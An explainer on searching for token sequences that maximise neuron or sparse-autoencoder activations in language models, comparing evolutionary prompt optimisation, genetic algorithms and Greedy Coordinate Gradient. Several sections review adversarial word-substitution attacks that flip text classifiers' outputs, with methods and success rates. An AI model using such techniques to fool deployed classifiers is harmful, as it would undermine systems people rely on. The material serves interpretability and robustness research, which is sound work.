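# Evolutionary search for token sequences that maximise a quantity inside a language model

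## The problem: choosing tokens to activate part of a model

A language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how such models arrive at their outputs, often need to know which texts make a particular one of these numbers large. They can search for such texts by repeatedly changing a text, measuring the number again and keeping the changes that raise it. Evolutionary search does this with a set of texts at once, while simpler methods improve a single text.

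### What there is to activate

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes these embeddings. Each token position has its own residual stream, a vector that begins as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, so the stream at the last token of a prompt can depend on the tokens before it.

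The neurons are in the multilayer perceptrons, which sit between the attention layers and process one position at a time. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) defines a neuron as one entry of the vector $\phi(W_{in}x + b_{in})$, where $x is the vector the perceptron reads from the residual stream, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $W_{in}$ and $b_{in}$ are learned in training. The value of that entry is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream when it is active, according to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). A perceptron layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. Pythia-12B, an open model often used in this field, has a stream of 5,120 dimensions, so by that rule it has about 20,000 neurons in every layer.

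Neurons are hard to study because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over a combination of neurons.

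A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns a residual-stream vector $z$ into a longer vector $h(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(zW_{enc} + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{z}$ of the original from $h(z)$. Training minimises

$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z) \rVert_1,$$

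so the network has to reconstruct $z$ accurately while keeping most entries of $h(z)$ at zero. Each entry of $h(z)$ is a latent. The expansion can be large: the autoencoders for the small model GPT-2 in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 latents over a stream of 768 dimensions, or some 43 times as many. The glossary in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) keeps "latent" apart from "feature", the true but unknown property of the data. Ideally the two coincide, but nothing guarantees it, and one reason to look for a latent's strongest inputs is to check.

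### Why search when one could scan?

The standard method is to run the model over a large corpus, record the activation of every neuron or latent at every token, and list the texts with the highest values. This involves no optimisation. The text at the top of the list is called the maximally activating dataset example. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article about image models, asks why anyone should construct an input when they could look through the dataset.

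Whether scanning or searching takes less compute depends on how many latents one wants to know about. One scan takes a fixed amount of compute and covers thousands of latents, whereas a search has to be run separately for each. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), a single search in Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one GPU. In *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), a search in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google, took about 80 seconds. A public autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents, so searching once for each at 80 seconds would take one GPU about 15 days. Scanning therefore takes far less compute for a survey, but search takes less for a handful of latents, or for an objective that combines several of them and for which nobody has compiled a list.

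More importantly, a search can find triggers that are rare or missing in a corpus. Thompson and colleagues studied a Pythia-12B neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and their search found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it. A scan would need to cover a great deal of text to find that misspelling. The search also found run-together phrases, such as "i.e. for example", that hardly anyone writes but that activate the neuron more strongly than either part alone.

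Properties that the latent distinguishes can also appear only together in the corpus. Cardoso and colleagues point out that if all the scanned texts about a subject are in one language, the top examples cannot show whether the latent responds to the subject or to the language. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case. The top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it fired mainly on recent celebrities, but search obtained stronger activations with famous people from the past.

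Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly may misrepresent what it ordinarily does. At activations below about 5, for instance, their "for example" neuron responds to many prompts that have nothing to do with examples. Search finds the inputs that produce the highest activations, but dataset examples are still better evidence of what produces moderate ones.

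### The objective and the size of the space

Let $\mathbf{t} = (t_1, \ldots, t_n)$ be a prompt of $n$ tokens, each from a vocabulary $V$, and let $f(\mathbf{t})$ be the number of interest. The task is to find

$$\mathbf{t}^* = \underset{\mathbf{t} \in V^n}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; f(\mathbf{t}).$$

A latent has one activation per token, so $f$ must reduce these to a single value. Cardoso and colleagues take the activation at the last token. Graham and colleagues take the largest activation anywhere in the prompt or, in a separate set of runs, the mean over all tokens. Under the mean, a prompt that repeats one moderately activating word may outscore a prompt with a single strongly activating one. The function $f$ does not have to measure a neuron or a latent. Thompson and colleagues also maximised how far a chosen next token scores above the highest-scoring alternative, and the alignment of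 the residual stream with a random direction.

Activation scales differ between latents, so a raw value of 8 means little by itself. Cardoso and colleagues therefore divide the activation of the prompt they find by that of the top dataset example. An activation ratio above 1 means that the prompt activates the latent more strongly than any example in the dataset.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{12} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{56}$ possible prompts of just 12 tokens. Each has $12 \times 49{,}999$, or about 600,000, neighbours that differ from it in a single token. The settings that Thompson and colleagues report imply about 77,000 scored prompts in a 200-second run, or nearly 400 a second. At that rate, scoring every neighbour of one prompt would take 26 minutes, so a method that makes hundreds of swaps in a row has to choose which neighbours to try.

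Images are easier in this respect because a pixel can change by a small amount, such as becoming one per cent brighter. To visualise a latent of an image network, *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the latent's activation. The gradient gives the slope of the activation with respect to every pixel, so it indicates a small change to the whole image that will almost certainly increase it. Thousands of these steps produce a picture. The method also penalises large pixel values and abrupt variation between neighbouring pixels, and transforms the image at random at every step, because the optimiser would otherwise raise the activation by adding high-frequency noise.

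Tokens can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies one per cent of the way from "dog" to "canine". Embeddings are continuous, so one can adjust them gradually, but the result generally doesn't match any token. Thompson and colleagues note from earlier work that replacing it with the nearest real token can lose much of the activation. The gradient can still give a rough estimate of which token swaps are worth trying, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses that estimate.

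### Fluency, and why unconstrained search produces gibberish

Cross-entropy measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For each token one takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i .$$

Perplexity is $e$ raised to this number. A perplexity of 100 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. A cross-entropy of 4.8 corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{4.8} \approx 121$, which would be high for a long document, but a model has little context at the start of a text. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large corpus of mostly English text, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so a 12-token prompt with a cross-entropy of 4.8 is only one standard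 deviation above the mean.

We can also use these figures to estimate how rare readable prompts are. A cross-entropy of 3.7 is a perplexity of about 40. If every position offered 40 plausible tokens, there would be $40^{12}$, or roughly $1.7 \times 10^{19}$, fluent prompts of 12 tokens, which is about one in $10^{37}$ of the whole space. The estimate is crude, but fluent prompts would still be a tiny fraction of the space after any plausible correction. Nothing in $f$ favours them, so a search that maximises $f$ alone ends up with what Cardoso and colleagues describe as incoherent mixtures of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

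Thompson and colleagues report two prompts that activate one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B to different degrees. The prompt "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" has an activation of 2.59 and a perplexity of 82. The prompt "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" reaches an activation of 6.71, but its perplexity is about 157,000. This is larger than the model's vocabulary, which means that the model gave these tokens, on average, a lower probability than if it had chosen uniformly at random.

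Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, the algorithm of Thompson and colleagues, counters this drift by subtracting a multiple of the cross-entropy from the objective. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency on a subset of their prompts (a correlation of 0.94), but they warn that very low values often come from one word repeated over and over. They accept only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they matched to human writing.

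### The evolutionary loop

Most of the algorithms for this problem are variations on four lines:

```
1  population = M starting prompts of n tokens each
2  candidates = r mutated copies of every prompt in the population
3  scores     = f for every candidate (one run of the model each)
4  population = the M best candidates; return to line 2 until time is up
```

A mutation usually replaces one token at one position. Some algorithms add crossover, which builds a candidate from parts of two parent prompts. Selection, in line 4, can simply keep the highest-scoring prompts, or it can reserve places for prompts that are good in different ways. If it chooses from both the old prompts and their mutated copies, the best score can never fall. Choosing only from the copies allows the best score to fall, which lets the search move away from a prompt that has stopped improving.

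In line 2, some methods use the token gradient to draw replacements from a shortlist instead of the whole vocabulary. Thompson and colleagues observe that with $M = 1$, such a shortlist and no fluency penalty, the loop becomes Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Evolutionary and gradient-guided search therefore overlap, and much of the comparison between them concerns what a population adds.

### Local optima and the three meanings of "restart"

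A local optimum is a prompt that no single-token swap improves, although better prompts exist. Thompson and colleagues describe a case specific to text. Suppose the best prompt contains a word that the tokenizer splits into two tokens. Inserting either token alone leaves a broken word, which makes the prompt less fluent and may not increase the activation. Inserting both would raise the score, but a search that changes one token at a time rejects the first before it can add the other.

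Testing every pair of swaps by brute force is impractical. A 12-token prompt has 66 pairs of positions and $49{,}999^2$ ways to refill each pair, which gives about 165 billion double-swap neighbours. Testing them all at 400 a second would take 13 years.

Thompson and colleagues ran their algorithm 60 times on the "for example" neuron, from different random starting prompts. The highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, which shows how much local optima matter. The common remedy is called "restart", but the term refers to three procedures that affect a population differently.

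An independent run starts from a new starting prompt or a new random seed and shares nothing with earlier runs. Repeating the search ten times and keeping the best result takes ten times as much compute as a single run, but no run can lead another into its local optimum.

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization does almost the opposite in its collapse restart. Every 30 iterations, the algorithm keeps one prompt, chosen by a partly random rule, and deletes the rest. Diversity drops to zero, then recovers as mutated copies of the remaining prompt refill the population, with no fresh material added. Thompson and colleagues report that prompts are typically much better within 10 iterations than they were before the restart, but they observed this without running a controlled comparison.

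Re-seeding replaces part of the population with new members. The idea is old in evolutionary computation. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) explains that selection removes weaker members so quickly that the rest converge on similar points, or even on a single one. *Currency exchange prediction using machine learning, genetic algorithms and technical analysis* (2018) describes the classic version, "random immigrants", which replaces the worst members with random ones at the end of each generation. The share replaced is adjustable, and *Using Neural Networks and Diversifying Differential Evolution for Dynamic Optimisation* (2020) treats a restart of the whole population, which amounts to an independent run, as the extreme case where the share is 100 per cent.

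In a space of $10^{56}$ prompts, random new prompts will nearly always score worse than those that hundreds of iterations have already improved, and so be removed at the next selection. Every 50 iterations, Graham and colleagues instead give the current prompts to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, and add its rewritten versions to the population. A rewrite can change many tokens together, so it can supply both halves of a split word at once. But it is less new than a random prompt would be, because it starts from prompts that the search has already found.

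## Genetic algorithms that see only the score

The evolutionary loop can run without the token gradient. A genetic algorithm runs the model on each candidate text and uses a single number from that run to select which texts to keep and combine. Most of the evidence on how well this works for text comes from research on classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Researchers searched for small rewordings that would change a classifier's answer but not a human reader's. They maximised the probability of a chosen category, whereas an interpretability researcher would maximise the activation of a neuron or latent. Their search also started from an existing text and had to stay close to it, so it covered far fewer possibilities than a free choice of 12 tokens.

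### Word substitution with a population

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, described an algorithm that several later studies reuse or compare against. Each mutation replaces one word, picked at random with a probability proportional to its number of close synonyms. Articles and prepositions are never picked. The algorithm finds up to eight synonyms within a fixed distance in a table of word vectors, then uses a separate language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words. It runs the classifier on the sentence with each of the four and greedily keeps the one that gives the target category the highest probability.

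The first population consists of 60 copies of the original text with one mutation each. In every later round, or generation, the best text passes on unchanged, so the best score never falls. To fill each of the other 59 slots, the algorithm draws two parents. If $F_i$ is the target probability of text $i$, the chance of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}.$$

This is fitness-proportional selection, so a text with twice the score becomes a parent twice as often. Crossover then builds a child by taking the word at each position from either parent with equal probability, and the child receives one mutation. The search stops when the classifier's output changes or after 20 generations. With four trial sentences per mutation, a full run scores about 5,000 sentences.

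The selection rule would need changes before it could be used to maximise activations. A text that scores 0.3 is three times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.1, but a text that scores 9.3 is only about 2% more likely than one that scores 9.1, although the gap is the same. The best prompt therefore has little advantage late in a run, when the whole population scores high. The rule also fails at the start if every text scores zero, because the formula then divides by zero. A classifier gives every sentence some probability, but a sparse latent is exactly zero on most texts. A fluency penalty can also make scores negative.

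GAversary, a more recent algorithm from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), avoids the last two problems by drawing parents through a softmax, which makes a text's chance of selection proportional to $e^{F_i}$. This rule accepts any number and depends only on the differences between scores, but it is very sensitive to their scale. A text that scores 0.2 higher than another is about 1.2 times as likely to be chosen, while one that scores 5 higher is about 148 times as likely. A gap of 5 is quite possible between two activations, and one prompt would then be a parent of nearly every child. Anyone using this rule on latents would have to rescale each latent's activations first.

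Alzantot and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,000 film reviews, cut to 100 words, and on 500 pairs of sentences for which a second model judged whether one follows from the other. It changed the classifier's answer for 97 per cent of the reviews, replacing 14.7 per cent of the words on average. For the sentence pairs, it succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and replaced 23 per cent of the words. Those sentences average only nine words, which leaves few places to make a change. A baseline that repeatedly applied the same mutation to a single copy of each review succeeded in 52 per cent of cases and replaced 19 per cent of the words.

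The gap between 97 and 52 per cent is weaker evidence that the population helps than they took it to be, because the two methods scored very different numbers of sentences. The rules allowed changes to at most 20 per cent of a review, or 20 words in 100. A single chain of 20 mutations scores about 80 sentences, while the genetic algorithm scores up to 5,000. The natural control would be to run 60 independent chains and keep the best result, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report a run without crossover, so even if the population explains the gap, we can't tell which part of the procedure is responsible.

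### The same search space for every algorithm

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) noted in *Searching for a Search Method* that papers proposing a new search algorithm usually also changed the rules about which replacements counted as valid. Looser rules leave more texts that fool the classifier, so the success rate can rise even if the search is no better. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues had this kind of advantage because its crossover could produce children that broke the rules its mutations obeyed. Yoo and colleagues removed the advantage by checking every child. If a child failed, they repeated the crossover up to 20 times, and if every attempt failed, they copied one of the parents.

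They compared the following algorithms under identical rules:

- Greedy search scores every allowed replacement at every position, makes the best one and repeats.
- Beam search does the same but keeps the best 4 or 8 texts at each step.
- Greedy search with word importance ranking first estimates how much each word matters, for instance by deleting it, and then works through the words in that order.
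- The genetic algorithm is that of Alzantot and colleagues, again with 60 texts and up to 20 generations.
- Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts, and crosses each with the best version of itself found so far and with the best text in the whole population.

The tests covered three sources of synonyms, three datasets and two classifiers. One classifier was tested on only two of the datasets, which makes 15 combinations. The figures below are for BERT, a transformer classifier, with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The numbers of model runs are averages over successful searches.

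| Method | Short film reviews: success | Model runs | Longer Yelp reviews: success | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than eight-text beam search in only one of the 15 combinations, and it needed more model runs in 11. It succeeded more often than plain greedy search in 10 combinations, though it used between 3 and 15 times as many runs. The five combinations where greedy search succeeded more often were all on the Yelp reviews. A likely reason is that the genetic algorithm's number of mutations is fixed in advance, while the number of words that might need changing grows with the length of the text.

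The researchers also tried different caps on the number of model runs, up to 20,000 for a Yelp review and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, word importance ranking did best under low caps, greedy and beam search overtook it under higher ones, and the two algorithms with 60 texts lagged behind.

Keeping a population of texts did help here, but only a little and with many more model runs, and the genetic algorithm's random mutations and crossover were a poor way to get that help. Beam search also keeps a population, in this case eight texts, but it tries every possible mutation and selects strictly by score. Greedy search is beam search with a single text, so comparing the two shows what the other seven texts add. Averaged over the 15 combinations, they raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points and took between 1.6 and 7 times as many model runs. Particle swarm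 optimisation had the highest success rate in many of the combinations. On average it beat eight-text beam search by 1.2 per cent, with 6.3 times as many runs.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) objected in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that even this comparison may be a poor test of search methods. Under the strictest of the three sets of rules, the average word in the synonym table has only 0.72 permitted replacements, which leaves almost nothing to search through. On short film reviews, random replacements, kept whenever they improved the score, succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time with 15 model runs, against 19.4 per cent for the genetic algorithm with about 2,660. When Berger and colleagues removed the rules, random replacement succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time and the genetic algorithm 99.6 per cent. Random replacement changed 37.5 per cent of the words, however, while the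 genetic algorithm changed 10.3 per cent and plain greedy search only 9.2 per cent. The objection is strong for the strictest rules but weaker for the other two sources of synonyms, which left more room for choice. The genetic algorithm failed to beat beam search there too.

The benchmark's ranking of algorithms probably doesn't carry over to activations. Greedy and beam search did well because they could score every permitted replacement, at most a few dozen per word. With a whole vocabulary to choose from, one complete greedy step would take the 26 minutes estimated earlier, so these methods are impractical without some way of shortening the list. A search against a classifier can also stop once the classifier changes its answer, whereas a search for the highest activation has no natural stopping point.

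Here too, a claim that a population helps should rest on a comparison with a single-prompt method that has the same permitted prompts and the same number of model evaluations. The single-prompt method should be allowed to divide its evaluations among independent runs.

In the best case Singh and colleagues report, GAversary cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent, while an earlier method, BAE, cut it only to 27.6 per cent. But GAversary changed almost twice as many words, and it doesn't limit how far a replacement may depart from the original in meaning or part of speech. Some of its lead may therefore come from these looser rules. Singh and colleagues first allowed 100 generations, then reduced the limit to 20 because later generations brought no improvement. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), a genetic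 algorithm took about 250 per cent more time per example than greedy search, even with a population of only 10 texts and 10 generations.

### Evolved images

Genetic algorithms have a longer and better record with images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures to raise an image classifier's confidence in each of 1,000 categories. Their algorithm keeps the best picture found so far for each category, and a mutated picture can replace the best one in any category. Mutating individual pixels gave a median confidence of 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations. Mutating a small network that generates the picture, so that one change could alter a whole pattern, gave 88.11 per cent after 5,000. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, replaced the classifier with recordings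 from the visual cortex of awake macaques, where no gradient exists. The evolved images made neurons fire more than large numbers of natural images did. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the same approach on artificial networks. For a unit that detects goldfish, their evolved image produced an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of 1.4 million photographs.

But other gradient-free optimisers often do better than the genetic algorithm. Xiao and Kreiman found it ahead of two alternatives in the early layers of one network and behind them in the late layers. When they made the responses noisy, like those of living neurons, it matched or beat both. That advantage doesn't help with a language model, whose activations are the same each time a prompt is presented. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared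 the genetic algorithm with CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best of them. CMA-ES reached activations 66 per cent higher in artificial networks and 44 per cent higher in recorded neurons. They traced the gain to local search along informative directions and to steps that shrink over time. Both require small changes, which tokens don't allow. The effect of the starting point also differs between images and text. In Xiao and Kreiman's experiments, the final activations from ten random starts had a standard deviation of less than 10 per cent, whereas the runs by Thompson and colleagues on their "for example" neuron ended at very different activations.

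### When crossover helps and when it breaks a prompt

Crossover is the one part of a genetic algorithm that beam search lacks, and its value depends on how the objective combines the tokens. Take two parents of four tokens each:

- Parent A: "for example green chair"
- Parent B: "seven often such as"

Suppose the first of two imaginary neurons gains one point for each of the tokens "for", "example", "such" and "as", wherever they appear. The second gains two points for the complete phrase "for example" and two for "such as", and nothing for a fragment. Both parents then score 2 on both neurons. If a coin toss decides the source of each token, there are 16 equally likely children, including exact copies of the parents:

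| Children out of 16 | Each token counts separately | Only whole phrases count |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the parents | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 6 | 6 |
| Worse | 5 | 9 |

When each token contributes to the score independently, children score as well as their parents on average, and selection can keep those that score higher. The benefit of combining parents grows with the number of useful changes they carry. If two long texts each contain eight equally helpful replacements, all in different places, a child inherits eight on average, but about two in 59 children inherit 12 or more. Mutation alone, adding one helpful replacement per generation, would need four generations to go from eight to 12.

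When only whole phrases count, most children are fragments such as "for often green as", and the average score falls by half. Copying longer stretches helps. If the child takes everything before a single cut from parent A and the rest from parent B, a cut in the middle gives "for example such as", which has both phrases. In a 12-token prompt, a random cut splits a given two-token word only one time in eleven. But even a well-placed cut separates words that depend on each other over a distance. An activation at the last token may rely on a word near the beginning, which the child may not inherit from the same parent.

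The word-substitution algorithms largely avoid this problem because all their texts are variants of one original. Singh and colleagues give the example "green grapes are very tasty", which can become "green apples are highly tasty". In both versions the second word is a fruit and the fourth is an adverb, so swapping words between two such variants usually leaves a readable sentence. Prompts evolved for a neuron from different random starts don't share an original sentence. If they instead descend from one recent ancestor, they differ in few places, so crossover has little to mix.

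Crossover may also have little advantage over greedy search here, which could explain the benchmark results. Yoo and colleagues suggest that word substitution against transformer classifiers is approximately submodular, meaning that a replacement adds less to a text that already contains others. Replacements then rarely depend on one another to be useful. Crossover works well in this case, but so does greedy search, which can add the replacements one by one without a second parent. Crossover has more to offer where a few tokens must occur together and several such groups contribute separately, provided that it copies each group whole. Greedy search can get stuck within a group, while crossover can combine groups that different parents have already completed. Formal results on crossover concern simplified problems with this structure, and a neuron's preferred prompts may not have it.

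A language model can also do the mixing. EvoPrompt, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a language model two parent prompts and asks it to write a new one that combines and varies them. The child is a readable instruction even if the parents have no words in common. PromptQuine, a 2025 method by Wang, Hu and Bing, instead evolves prompts by deleting tokens from a set of worked examples, often until the remainder looks like gibberish. Allowing only deletions leaves far fewer options at each step. A 100-token prompt has 100 possible single deletions, but about five million single-token swaps with a vocabulary of 50,000. Both methods select prompts by how well a model performs a task with them, such as sorting reviews correctly, and use no internal activations. A prompt can do well on that measure without activating any particular neuron strongly, so the results are evidence about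 the operators but do not show how high an activation such a search could reach.

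## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: improving one prompt, one token at a time

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) improves one prompt at a time. It uses the model's weights to estimate, in a single calculation, how every possible one-token swap would change the objective. It then runs the model only on swaps with good estimates, so it doesn't need to choose replacements purely at random. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization draws its mutations from the same calculation, so a weakness in the estimate affects both methods.

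### The token gradient

To take a gradient with respect to a token, we first write the token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has a row for every token, so multiplying the one-hot vector by it gives the chosen token's row, which is the embedding the model would have looked up. Cardoso and colleagues point out that matrix multiplication is differentiable, unlike looking up a row. The objective therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry of the vector, including the entries for tokens that aren't in the prompt.

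Let $x_{i,v}$ be the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, $w_v$ the embedding of that token, and $g_i$ the gradient of the objective $f$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,v}} = g_i \cdot w_v .$$

These slopes, one for each token at each position, make up the token gradient. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is

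$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,a}} = g_i \cdot (w_b - w_a).$$

The estimate is first-order, meaning it extends the slope at the current token in a straight line to the new token.

Getting every $g_i$ takes one forward pass, which computes $f$, and one backward pass, which computes how $f$ depends on each embedding. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the estimates for all 600,000 neighbours of a 12-token prompt take little more time than scoring three prompts.

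A sparse autoencoder latent is exactly zero on many texts. On those texts every entry of the token gradient is also zero, so the shortlist is arbitrary. A search can avoid this by maximising the latent's value before the ReLU, or by starting from a prompt that already activates the latent a little.

### A small example

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. A prompt has three positions with embeddings $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the objective is

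$$f = e_1 e_2 + 5e_3 - 2e_3^2 .$$

The current prompt is "B C A", so $f = 1 \times 2 + 0 = 2$. The slopes at the three positions are $e_2 = 2$, $e_1 = 1$ and $5 - 4e_3 = 5$. Multiplying each slope by the change in the embedding gives the estimates for all nine possible swaps:

| Position | Swap | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B → A | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | B → C | +2 | +2 |
| 1 | B → D | +4 | +4 |
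| 2 | C → A | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | C → B | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | C → D | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | A → B | +5 | +3 |
| 3 | A → C | +10 | +2 |
| 3 | A → D | +15 | −3 |

At position 1 the objective is linear in the embedding, so the estimate is exact and ranks D first. At position 3 the objective rises until $e_3 = 1.25$ and then falls. The slope at A does not reflect the fall, so the estimate ranks the swap to D as the best of the nine, although it is the worst.

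Making the swap with the highest estimate would lower the objective from 2 to −1. If the search instead took the top-ranked token at each position and ran the model on all three candidates, it would find that D is bad at position 3 but good at position 1, and would raise the objective to 6. Exact scoring can't correct errors in the estimates for tokens that are left off the shortlist. With a shortlist of two tokens per position, the search would test D and C at position 3 but never B, the best token there.

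### HotFlip, AutoPrompt and ARCA

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to change single characters in news items so that a classifier would assign the wrong topic. In one case, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label for an item about Soweto from "World" to "Science/Technology", with 95 per cent confidence. HotFlip also handles insertions and deletions, treating each as a series of character swaps that shift the rest of the word.

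HotFlip ranks changes by their estimates alone. For a sequence of changes, it adds up the estimates, taking a new gradient after each change. A beam search that keeps $b$ texts and makes $r$ changes therefore needs only about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact scoring would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept 10 texts and changed at most 10 per cent of the characters. Their beam search succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the items, even when they required the classifier to be 90 per cent confident in its wrong answer. Greedy search did worse, especially when they required high confidence.

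*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) added the exact check. The method works on one position at a time, using the gradient to shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates, then running the model with each one and keeping the best. The current token's slope is the same for every replacement, so the method can leave it out and rank tokens by $g_i \cdot w_v$. Computing these products for the whole vocabulary takes as many multiplications as the model's last step of scoring every possible next token.

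Shin and colleagues wanted to find words that would show what a language model had learned in training. They placed a few adjustable tokens and a blank after a film review, then searched for tokens that made the model fill the blank with a word matching the reviewer's opinion. For the model RoBERTa, the search found "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these tokens, the model classified 91.4 per cent of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 per cent for a phrase the researchers wrote by hand.

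The estimate still depends on the token currently in place. ARCA, an algorithm from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), reduces this dependence by trying several random tokens at the position, computing a gradient for each, and using the average gradient to choose the shortlist. The paper conjectures that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate over long distances, since a first-order estimate gets worse further from the point where it was computed.

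In the small example, the slope at position 3 is 5 with A in place, 1 with B, −3 with C and −7 with D. The average is −1, so the averaged estimate correctly puts D last. But it also puts B and C below A, although both are better. No straight line can describe a curve that rises and then falls, so ARCA still needs exact scoring. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) gives pseudocode for the algorithm. It runs ARCA with 10 random tokens per gradient and 700 shortlisted candidates per update, or about 490,700 forward passes per search.

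ARCA also treats fluency differently from other parts of the objective. A token affects a prompt's cross-entropy through its own probability given the earlier tokens and through the model's predictions for later tokens. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the effect on later predictions. But one forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position, so ARCA includes the token's own probability exactly and uses the gradient for the rest.

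### GCG step by step

GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a shortlist at every position with a random choice among them:

```
1  gradient   = token gradient of f at the current prompt
2  shortlists = for each position, the k tokens with the highest gradient
3  candidates = r copies of the prompt; in each copy, replace the token at
                one random position with a random token from its shortlist
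4  scores     = f for each candidate (one run of the model each)
5  prompt     = the best candidate; return to line 1 until time is up
```

An AutoPrompt step tests many tokens at one position, while a GCG step spreads its tests over the whole prompt. If the estimates at one position are misleading, as at position 3 in the small example, GCG can still improve the prompt at another position.

Despite its name, GCG usually doesn't make the best swap. Thompson and colleagues used prompts of 12 tokens and shortlists of 512, which gives 6,144 shortlisted swaps, about 1 per cent of all neighbours. Each step tests 32 of these per prompt, so even if the best swap is on a shortlist, the chance of testing it in a given step is about 0.5 per cent. GCG also has no reliable test for a local optimum, because all 32 candidates may well score worse than the current prompt even when hundreds of better swaps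 remain untested. Line 5 accepts the best candidate even if it scores lower than the current prompt, so the search should record the best prompt it has found.

Increasing $r$ makes each step more thorough but leaves fewer steps for the same amount of computation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) used a 20-token prompt, a shortlist of 256 replacements for each position, and 512 candidates per step. With these settings, each step has about a 10 per cent chance of testing any particular shortlisted swap, but takes 16 times as many model runs as a step with 32 candidates.

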